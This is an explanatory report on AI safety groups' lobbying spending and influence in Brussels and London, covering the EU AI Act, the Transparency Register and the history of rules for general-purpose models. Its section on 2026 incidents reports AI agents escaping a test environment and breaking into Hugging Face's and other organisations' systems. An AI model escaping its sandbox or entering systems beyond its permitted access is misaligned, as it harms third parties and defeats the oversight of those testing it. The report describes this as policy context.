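# AI safety advocacy spending in Brussels, London and other capitals outside the United States

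## What are AI safety groups trying to influence in Brussels and London?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI, such as serious cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, or AI that helps people build biological weapons. Much of it comes from safety organisations, which are non-profits whose main stated aim is to reduce those risks. They differ from digital-rights groups, which focus mainly on issues such as surveillance and discrimination, and from industry bodies, which represent companies.

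Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are American, but safety organisations also work in other capitals, especially Brussels and London. The EU has a binding law on these models, the AI Act. In the UK, a government institute tests them, but no law governs them.

### How the EU makes a law and fills in the detail

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws. A proposal becomes law only if the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, agree on the same text. Each body examines the text and may amend it, in up to three rounds called readings. As the Council explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, negotiators from the two bodies and the Commission can meet informally at any stage to seek a compromise. These meetings are called trilogues, and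 each institution must formally approve any agreement reached in them. More than 85% of laws passed under this procedure are agreed at the end of the first reading or the start of the second, so most chances to change a text come early.

Lobbyists can therefore approach several groups of people. Commission officials write the first draft, and parliamentary committees prepare the Parliament's position. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points, and a committee of the member states' ambassadors handles the politically sensitive ones. Those experts and ambassadors act for their governments, so a group that wants to change the Council's text may have more success lobbying in Berlin or Paris than in Brussels.

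After the AI Act's adoption, the Commission can still change some of its technical provisions by "delegated act", a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission also issues guidelines, which are not legally binding but show how it will enforce the Act. Outside experts draft codes of practice, and standards bodies work on technical standards that may later take over part of the codes' role.

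The three institutions can also amend the law, and did so in 2026 with a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Its largest change concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), duties for many of these systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which safety organisations care about most.

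Enforcement of the AI Act is split between national authorities and the Commission. National authorities check most AI systems, but member states have been slow to set them up. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. A board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel and an advisory forum with seats for industry, academia and civil society give advice. An organisation interested only in frontier models can therefore concentrate on one office, while a privacy campaigner may have to deal with 27 national regulators.

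### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Marcelin's examples include GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

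Under the Act's Article 53, which the European Commission publishes in annotated form, every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and hand it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

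Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Systemic risk also triggers a second set of duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among these risks, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These risks overlap heavily with the concerns of safety organisations.

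The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute in total, a hundred times the rough test for a general-purpose model. A provider that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel. Article 51, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes that necessary. Raising it would remove the automatic presumption for some models without a new vote on the whole Act, so groups have reason to lobby over the threshold long after the law has passed.

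The Act's duties took effect in stages. The Act has been in force since August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Most of the later dates come from the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and its page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Date | What happened or happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
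| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus amendments enter into force | Lewis Silkin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines | European Commission |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | European Commission |

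The EU AI Office's new powers began in August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and then require changes, up to withdrawal of the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

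The statute gives little detail on what a good risk assessment looks like, and the Code of Practice supplies much of it. The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use it to show compliance, while one that declines must prove compliance some other way and, as Christoph notes, can expect more requests for information. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is the most prominent company not to sign.

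Independent experts wrote the Code. The title page of the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists only nine names. The wording matters because the Code leaves much to the companies. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that the Code specifies the points at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Safety organisations had an interest in making the text stricter and AI companies in keeping it loose, and both will have the same interest in any revision.

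### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. On 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) used a previously unknown flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The Portuguese outlet ECO, in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), puts the number of agents at more than 700. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left those tests connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak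 passwords or access points with no password. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel of further incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testers, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European sites among the targets.

Loss of control had been one of several hypothetical risks, but it now had named victims, some of them in Europe, just as the AI Office's powers began. The Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). For much of the year, the debate in Brussels had been about how far to lighten the Act. By autumn, safety organisations could point to a real break-in when they asked the Commission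 to use its existing powers.

### London: an institute but no statute

The UK has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models and publishes research on them, but it relies on developers to cooperate. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give AISI access to one model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Campaigners in London are therefore mostly trying to get a law passed, while those in Brussels are trying to shape and defend an existing one.

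How much the groups can change depends on whom they persuade. Ministers decide what goes into government bills, control most of the time in the House of Commons and usually have a majority there. They can also act without legislation, for instance by giving AISI more money. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs who question ministers and experts and publish recommendations, which the government is expected to answer but need not accept. Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, can ask questions, propose amendments and introduce their own bills, but few of these bills become law without the government's help. Peers, the members of the House of Lords, can amend government bills and delay most bills by about a year, but the Commons can eventually overrule them.

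Two proposals from 2026 show the limits of support in Parliament. In September the backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Peers also proposed amendments to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. As Mondaq (2026) reports, the government rejected this "kill switch", and the Cabinet Office told BBC News that the UK could not simply turn AI off. The amendments could still go forward, though with much poorer prospects. The July break-ins had plainly drawn attention to both proposals but had not won either one a minister's support, so the number of sympathetic MPs and peers is not a reliable measure of policy change.

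### Four ways to spend money on politics

*Lobbying* is a direct attempt to influence legislators, ministers or officials on a policy, for example by meeting a Commission official or sending an MEP a draft amendment. *Research offered to officials* is analysis they can use, whether or not they asked for it. In a typical case, Pour Demain, a think tank with Swiss roots, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *Public campaigning* works through voters and the press, using open letters, advertising or petitions. *Electoral spending* is money meant to affect who wins an election, whether given to a candidate or party or spent on independent advertising. Its best-known American vehicle is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate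 with candidates.

The main safety organisations combine the first three in different proportions. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lobbies EU institutions, publishes a regular newsletter on the AI Act and has run some of the field's best-known open letters. The Future Society and Pour Demain mix policy research with lobbying, as does CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that also works to inform the public. SaferAI, also French, focuses more on technical work, such as rating how well companies manage risk. GovAI, a British research centre, campaigns least. One of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was among the nine experts named on the Code's safety chapter. That role is not lobbying, but it may carry more influence than many meetings. ControlAI campaigns most, lobbying British parliamentarians and calling publicly for a ban on superintelligence.

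A single action can be both lobbying and campaigning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. It asked for full enforcement of the rules on frontier AI and for the capacity to check companies' claims instead of relying on their own declarations. The letter was lobbying because of what it asked for, and also campaigning because it was public. The distinction matters because the law may treat spending differently depending on whether it pays for a study, a meeting or an advertisement near an election.

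None of the European work described here is electoral, so the comparison with American election spending is uneven, and the law limits each kind of spending differently. Money spent on advocacy outside the US might still buy more influence over frontier AI than the same money spent on American elections, because the EU already has a binding law, one office enforces it for general-purpose models, and the fines scale with worldwide turnover. But the companies are mostly in America, and a rule won cheaply in Brussels is worth little if they can ignore it or if the Commission would have written it anyway. A fair test needs to establish what the organisations spent, whether the spending changed a rule, and whether the rule changed what developers do.

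## How much do safety organisations spend in Brussels, and what does the register leave out?

The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and GovAI together spend an estimated total of roughly €0.9 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. Companies that lobby in Brussels must declare their lobbying costs in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that seek to influence its institutions. Non-profits such as these three need only declare their total budgets, which may also pay for research, events and work in other countries. The estimate is therefore based on staff numbers, which every registrant gives, and on the lobbying figure that one of the three chose to publish.

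### What an entry in the register contains

Registration is voluntary in principle, but lobbyists need it for some kinds of access. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered organisations, and the Parliament requires registration for long-term entry badges and for speaking at committee hearings. In December 2024 the Commission extended the rule on meetings to more than 1,400 of its officials, as Kergueno explains in *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Members of the Parliament can still meet unregistered lobbyists.

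The register covers meetings, but also position papers, research, open letters, conferences and advertising if their purpose is to influence EU policy. An analyst who writes a paper to change a draft guideline therefore counts as a lobbyist for part of her working time, even if she never meets an official.

The register's rules exempt some work. Experts who answer a direct and specific request from an EU institution and people who act in a strictly personal capacity do not have to register. Unplanned meetings are also exempt. These exemptions matter for safety organisations because much of what they offer officials is expertise. Markus Anderljung's work on the Code of Practice, for example, may not appear in GovAI's figures.

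An entry lists the laws an organisation is trying to influence, its financial details and the people involved. The organisation must count everyone who takes part in this work, including interns and volunteers, and give the share of working time each person spends on it. The register then converts these shares into full-time equivalents (FTE). LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), an archived copy of that group's entry, lists one person at 75% of full time, two at 50% and one at 25%, which makes four people but only 2 FTE.

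Organisations supply almost all of this information themselves. LobbyFacts, a website that two campaign groups run to make the register easier to search, warns that the information may be unverified. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found duplicate registrations and incomplete or inconsistent financial data, but noted that the register's staff had recently improved their checks.

### Who has to declare lobbying costs

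What an organisation must reveal about its money depends on whose interests it represents.

| Interests represented | Financial information required |
|---|---|
| Its own commercial interests, or those of its members | Estimated yearly cost of lobbying, as a range |
| Those of clients, as a consultancy or law firm | Names of clients and the revenue from each, as a range |
| Non-commercial interests | Total budget, main types of funding and the names of large donors |

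A company's estimate must include pay for staff who lobby, a proportionate share of rent and other office costs, advertising, events, outside consultants and part of its fees to trade associations. Legal form alone does not determine an organisation's group. A trade association for technology companies must declare its lobbying costs even if it is legally a non-profit, because its members are businesses.

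Charities, think tanks and campaign groups normally count as non-commercial. They have to name a donor only if the donation exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of their total budget. A group with a €1 million budget can therefore accept €15,000 without naming the donor, while a group with a €100,000 budget cannot. An organisation with eleven equal donors would not have to name any of them.

Before 20 September 2021, these bodies also had to declare a lobbying budget. The requirement ended after the three main EU institutions adopted a new agreement on the register, under which the financial information an organisation must disclose depends on the type of interest it represents. The change has some logic, since readers can guess who pays for Meta's lobbying but not who funds a think tank, so a think tank's funding sources may be more useful to know than its lobbying budget.

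However, the two kinds of figure now measure different things. Transparency International EU warns in its Integrity Watch EU database, *Lobbyists*, that comparisons between the categories are misleading, since only a small part of a non-commercial body's global budget goes on EU lobbying. It wants the same reporting rules for everyone.

Organisations also choose their own category, and the auditors saw a risk that a body funded by others could claim to represent its own interests and so avoid disclosing its funders. Newly formed organisations can go up to 24 months without declaring a budget, which could hide a good deal of spending in a field with many young groups.

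### What the safety organisations declare

The most useful figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reported in a free-text field of its register entry that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including staff salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. These details come from Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, a machine-made page that includes a March 2026 check of its claims against the register. The page gives the register's staff numbers as 3.25 FTE and six people, but it earlier gave 2.5 FTE and five people, so the staff number is less certain than the spending.

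The Future Society gave no lobbying figure. It declared a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and named five contributors who together gave €1.92 million of it. The rules did not require it to name one of them, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave less than 10% of the budget. Another, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave €377,000, but it manages money on behalf of other donors, and the entry does not identify whose money this was. The Future Society also runs an annual conference whose sponsors include companies and law firms. Each sponsor supplies about 1% of the budget, too little for the rules to require naming it.

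The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is much larger, but AI is only one of its four subjects, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent €7.28 million in 2025 and had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff. For comparison, *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a paper for the French government's planning office, ranks MCC Brussels as the city's third best-funded think tank, with €6 million a year.

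As a Dutch foundation, the Centre also completes a Dutch disclosure form for charities, which lists lobbying and advocacy spending separately. The Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement* lists €939,563 for 2025, up from €610,720 in 2024. In an earlier filing, the Centre for Future Generations (2024) reported €417,386 for 2023, so its advocacy spending more than doubled in two years. That spending may not keep growing at the same rate, since the Centre drew on its reserves to cover about €1.7 million of its 2025 spending and says it wants to stay at its present size.

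The €939,563 covers all four subjects and includes work outside Brussels. Not all of the Centre's AI work concerns safety rules. In 2025 much of it promoted a "CERN for AI", a large public research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre therefore only partly fits the label "safety organisation", and the table shows it separately from the other three in the estimate below.

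| Organisation | Lobbying staff | Lobbying or advocacy spending | Total budget or spending | Main donors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 3.25 FTE, 6 people (seen March 2026) | €446,619 (2024) | – | – | Longterm Wiki |
| The Future Society | 2 FTE, 4 people (September 2024) | none declared | €1,990,992 (2023) | DALHAP Investments €750,000; Silicon Valley Community Foundation €377,000; Future of Life Institute €365,000; Laidir Foundation €274,000 | LobbyFacts |
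| GovAI | 1.1 FTE (unconfirmed) | – | – | – | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | – | €939,563 (2025, all subjects) | €7,282,136 (2025) | Seed money from two foundations | Centre for Future Generations |

A dash means the table is missing a value, though the register may include it. The table also omits Pour Demain, SaferAI and CeSIA, which all work on the AI Act, so any total for the listed groups understates spending across the field.

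The Future Society's entry gives some idea of what its 2 FTE did. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings with senior people at the Commission between August 2022 and June 2024. Two have the same date, official and subject, so the true number is probably six. Five concerned the AI Act, four of them with Werner Stengg, who worked on digital policy in the office of a Commission vice-president. A small staff was evidently enough to reach one well-placed adviser several times. The list leaves out meetings with members of the Parliament and with more junior Commission officials, whose meetings the Commission did not publish at the time.

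### What the technology industry declares

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two campaign groups behind LobbyFacts, regularly add up the lobbying spending that the digital industry declares. Their October 2025 study put the total at €151 million a year. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives their earlier totals as €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. The number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 in 2023 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. 437 of the industry's lobbyists had badges that let them into the European Parliament. The Future Society had no badges in 2024, and Longterm Wiki found none for the Future of Life Institute.

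The industry's advantage comes from a few very large lobbies and a large number of smaller ones. Meta spends €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, as Kroet reports in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Meta spends about 22 times as much as the Future of Life Institute. But the study covered 733 digital industry groups, according to TechCentral.ie (2025), and most of them are small. They average about €206,000 and 1.2 FTE, each less than half the Future of Life Institute's figure.

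The total could be too low or too high. Companies declare their spending in ranges, and the campaigners generally counted the bottom of each range, which lowers the total. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) adds that some companies may be under-reporting. But the register's rules also let two organisations declare the same money. When a company pays a trade association to lobby, the company declares part of its fee and the association declares its own lobbying costs, so some euros are counted twice unless the campaigners corrected for this. Both campaign groups want tighter limits on corporate lobbying, so they have an interest in a large number, but they work from the companies' own declarations.

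In June 2026 the same campaigners published a report in which the technology industry's figure is reportedly about €73 million, less than half the earlier €151 million. The difference does not show that spending fell, because the 2026 report counts only the 173 companies and associations, across all industries, that declare at least €1 million each (LobbyControl, 2026). A typical digital group spends far less than that and is left out, while Meta, Microsoft and Apple are included. The €151 million is the better figure for comparison with small non-profits because it also includes small registrants.

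Across all industries, the 173 large spenders declared €381.75 million, 7.8% more than they had declared a year earlier. One press report, *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026), describes the sum as spending planned for 2026, while The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) treats it as money already spent. The second reading fits the register's rules better, because companies declare costs for their last completed financial year.

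### What the safety groups' lobbying probably costs

The Future of Life Institute spent €446,619 and had 3.25 full-time-equivalent lobbyists, or about €137,000 per lobbyist. The industry spent €151 million and had 890, or about €170,000 per lobbyist. Both figures include outside consultants, and the industry's also includes offices and advertising, so neither is a salary. The two rates are close enough to roughly estimate spending by groups that declare staff but no costs.

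The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and GovAI have 6.35 full-time-equivalent staff between them. The estimate of their spending depends on which rate is used and which staff number for the Future of Life Institute is right.

| Assumption | Combined staff | Cost per FTE | Combined cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's rate, with 3.25 FTE | 6.35 FTE | €137,000 | €0.87 million |
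| Future of Life Institute's rate, with 2.5 FTE | 5.6 FTE | €179,000 | €1.00 million |
| Industry's rate | 6.35 FTE | €170,000 | €1.08 million |

The total stays near €1 million in each case. Including all of the Centre for Future Generations' advocacy spending would raise it to about €2 million at most, but that spending also covers lobbying on brain implants and solar geoengineering. If AI, one of the Centre's four subjects, accounted for a quarter of the spending, the Centre would add about €235,000.

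Treating a non-profit's declared budget as its lobbying budget could overstate its lobbying spending about sevenfold. The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations alone have combined budgets of more than €9 million. If The Future Society spent as much per FTE as the Future of Life Institute, its 2 FTE would cost about €275,000, or 14% of its budget. Advocacy accounts for 13% of the Centre's spending.

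The industry has about 140 times as many lobbyists as the three safety groups. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance over frontier AI, because the industry's 890 lobbyists also work on competition law, online content, privacy and chips. Nobody publishes what share of their work goes to AI. If it were a tenth, the industry would still have the equivalent of about 14 AI lobbyists for each one at the safety groups. Many of the 733 digital groups have no general-purpose model of their own, and some may want stricter rules for the companies that do.

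The estimate also mixes figures from different years, even within a single entry, because organisations update their staff numbers as they change but report costs for the last completed year. If the Future of Life Institute hired more people after 2024, the €137,000 rate is too low. The GovAI number is unconfirmed. Each organisation also makes its own judgement about staff time, and think tanks can reasonably disagree about when research becomes lobbying. The Future Society, for instance, counted time spent on research and interviews about the EU's AI rules. A stricter definition would reduce its 2 FTE, perhaps by a lot.

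For the comparison with American elections, €1 million a year is a reasonable figure for these three groups' direct lobbying in Brussels and a minimum for the whole field. It excludes some of what donors pay to make that lobbying possible.

### Money that the register misses

Training is one such cost. The Talos fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, had a projected budget of €2.5 million for 2026, almost three times the three groups' estimated lobbying costs. Training a future official or think-tank analyst isn't an attempt to change a particular law, so it has no obvious place in the register. But donors who want to influence AI policy may well consider it a better investment than another lobbyist, and a full account of their spending in Brussels should include it.

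Grants between organisations are also hard to follow. The Future of Life Institute gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, about 18% of the recipient's budget. The institute's figure of €446,619 for the following year covers its own advocacy and appears to leave out such grants. But adding up every group's budget could count this money twice, once for the donor and once for the recipient.

The EU publishes less data about lobbying in national capitals. An organisation that tries to change the Council's position by talking to ministries in Berlin can count the staff time in its EU entry, but the meetings do not appear in the Commission's lists. National registers fill only part of the gap. Germany's Bundestag lobby register has fields for costs and staff, but an entry that names Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, gives zero for both in 2025.

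The industry also funds think tanks, which falls outside its declared lobbying. Blum looked at about twenty Brussels think tanks with budgets above €500,000 and found that American players, especially technology companies, were the main source of money apart from the EU institutions. He calls his estimates conservative because some think tanks publish every donor and amount while others are vague. He worries that the money available makes some questions more likely to be studied than others. The same could be true of foundations that fund research on AI risk. Blum does not claim that donors dictate results, and he points out that researchers often approach foundations with their own projects.

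Other non-profits also want strict AI rules. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, pools money from several foundations to support digital-rights groups. Its grants should be left out of an estimate of safety spending, but they matter for any claim about results. A rights group and a safety group may ask for the same amendment, and the cost of winning it then includes what both spent.

### Who gets the meetings

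Lobbyists need access to officials as well as money and staff. Kergueno's analysis of the register in April 2026 found that NGOs made up 27% of the 17,269 registered organisations but took part in only 16% of the Commission's published meetings since December 2024. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests. Five hundred organisations accounted for 47% of the 27,523 meetings.

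These figures cover every subject from farming to defence, so they cannot show how often safety organisations met the AI Office. They also do not prove that officials turn NGOs away, because a small NGO with one lobbyist may request few meetings, while a large company can send different people to discuss different laws. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that non-profits generally make up for their smaller budgets with better access. The Future Society's repeated meetings with one adviser are only slight evidence that safety groups are an exception on AI.

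The published data have improved a great deal since the Commission's new rules took effect. In less than a year and a half, the Commission logged more meetings than in its previous five-year term, and 4,112 organisations joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds in most earlier years. Much of that increase reflects better reporting, so it is weak evidence that lobbying itself grew.

The Parliament's records are harder to use. Its members had logged 63,518 meetings since June 2024, but only slightly more than half of those entries give lobbyists' official register names. Transparency International EU, for example, appears under several versions of its name. A researcher counting the safety organisations' meetings with members would have to search for each version by hand, and would still miss any meetings that members did not log.

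## Did safety lobbying change the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

The EU's final rules for general-purpose models are much closer to what safety organisations wanted than the Commission's first proposal, which set no specific duties for these models. How much the organisations contributed is harder to determine, because digital-rights groups and many members of the European Parliament also wanted rules, and the success of ChatGPT made the question urgent. The safety organisations probably helped to raise the subject early and to get independent testing into the Code of Practice, but the published evidence does not prove that any particular clause came from them.

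Much of the evidence on what companies asked for comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained lobbying papers and minutes through freedom-of-information requests. The papers are good evidence of this, but the group's judgements about what the lobbying achieved call for more caution, because it campaigns against corporate influence and tends to treat any outcome a company wanted as a lobbying success.

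### How the models entered the draft, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example. A model that could screen applicants, translate contracts and write poems had no single intended use, so its developer escaped most duties. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes showing that the Commission had seen no need to define such systems because it planned to regulate only high-risk uses.

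Safety researchers objected within four months of the Commission's proposal. The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August. Six days later, academics at Cambridge and Valencia followed with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They urged the Commission to decide how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, before those systems dominated the market. They also noted that the draft left unclear which company had to comply when one adapted another's model for legal or medical decisions, and proposed a European database of AI safety incidents.

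The Council added general-purpose systems to its text in November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency. Under an early draft quoted in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Since the Act's duties depended on intended purpose, that wording would have left most developers with few obligations.

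France took over the presidency in 2022 and proposed real requirements, though developers would have checked their own compliance. Minutes from May show that some governments welcomed the idea and others wanted these systems left out altogether. The Future of Life Institute had already put general-purpose systems first in its March paper, *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). In May it went further with draft articles, published as *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). These would have required developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse and register their systems. Before sale, the systems would also have needed a formal check called a conformity assessment, involving an outside organisation that governments authorise to certify products (a "notified body").

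The companies wanted these duties to fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves and that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible" to meet. Microsoft saw no need for a section on them. OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper that September making a similar argument about GPT-3, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), which relays a TIME investigation. OpenAI later told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. BSA, a software trade body that Microsoft created, urged the EU to reject the proposals, and the US government sent the Council an informal paper with many of the same objections.

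In December 2022 the Council agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, which safety organisations had wanted the text to cover. But it left the Commission to decide which requirements, after a consultation and an impact assessment that would take at least a year and a half. It also exempted developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

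### Parliament, Paris and Berlin in 2023

*The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in February 2023, concluded that the companies' "lobby blitz" had worked, since both Parliament and Council had postponed the question of how to regulate general-purpose models. That conclusion was outdated by March, when the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

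Lobbying of Parliament peaked that month, with 67 recorded meetings on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that industry and trade associations took part in 185 of the 277 AI meetings that MEPs recorded in 2023, while civil society groups took part in about one in ten. Parliament then dropped the idea of classifying all these systems as high-risk. In June it adopted a new Article 28b, which covered "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

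Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the retreat from the high-risk label to lobbying, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* describes the retreat as a success for OpenAI, which had encouraged a separate category for foundation models. However, Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, had objected that the label would cover many activities that posed no risk, and Parliament needed centre-right votes. The retreat might therefore have happened without OpenAI's lobbying.

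In July, the Future of Life Institute set out its requests for the final negotiations in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). The institute wanted the same duties for every general-purpose system because it thought a separate class of foundation models would encourage companies to change how they sold their models to avoid the stricter rules. It also asked for outside assessment before release, "know-your-customer" checks on the businesses using a model, deletion of the Council's exemption, and an independent EU body to oversee developers.

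In their papers from that autumn, the companies asked for nearly the opposite. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for a high-risk purpose. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. The US government suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

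By October the negotiators were considering a top tier for very capable models, with regular outside checks. The Future Society estimated that it would cover about ten providers. On 13 October, days before the press first reported the tiered approach, Microsoft told governments that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier.

France, Germany and Italy posed a bigger threat to the rules. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up then only a few months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that Parliament's provisions would effectively prevent European language models from emerging. He also helped start *Open Letter EU AI Act*, in which about 150 European companies asked for the text to be revised. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing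 the AI Act* (2023), Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. Germany had a similar interest in its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. In November the three governments reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The Centre for Future Generations was among those calling for the rules to stay, in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*.

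The institutions reached a compromise in December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. It imposed some basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. Parliament had wanted to require risk assessment for all foundation models, so the companies had greatly reduced the number of models this requirement would affect. But the three governments, which had wanted no binding rules for these models, accepted some.

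Observers disagreed about who had won. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other watchdogs overstated the case when they complained that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI, since it includes binding duties and fines. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw a significant shift from reactive to proactive regulation but doubted whether the EU could enforce it.

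The watchdogs thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha did more to decide the outcome than Google or Microsoft. Mistral had about eighteen employees at the time. If the watchdogs are right, a small company with a government on its side had more influence than companies with much larger lobbying budgets. That would be encouraging for small non-profits, but no government wanted a safety organisation to succeed the way France wanted Mistral to.

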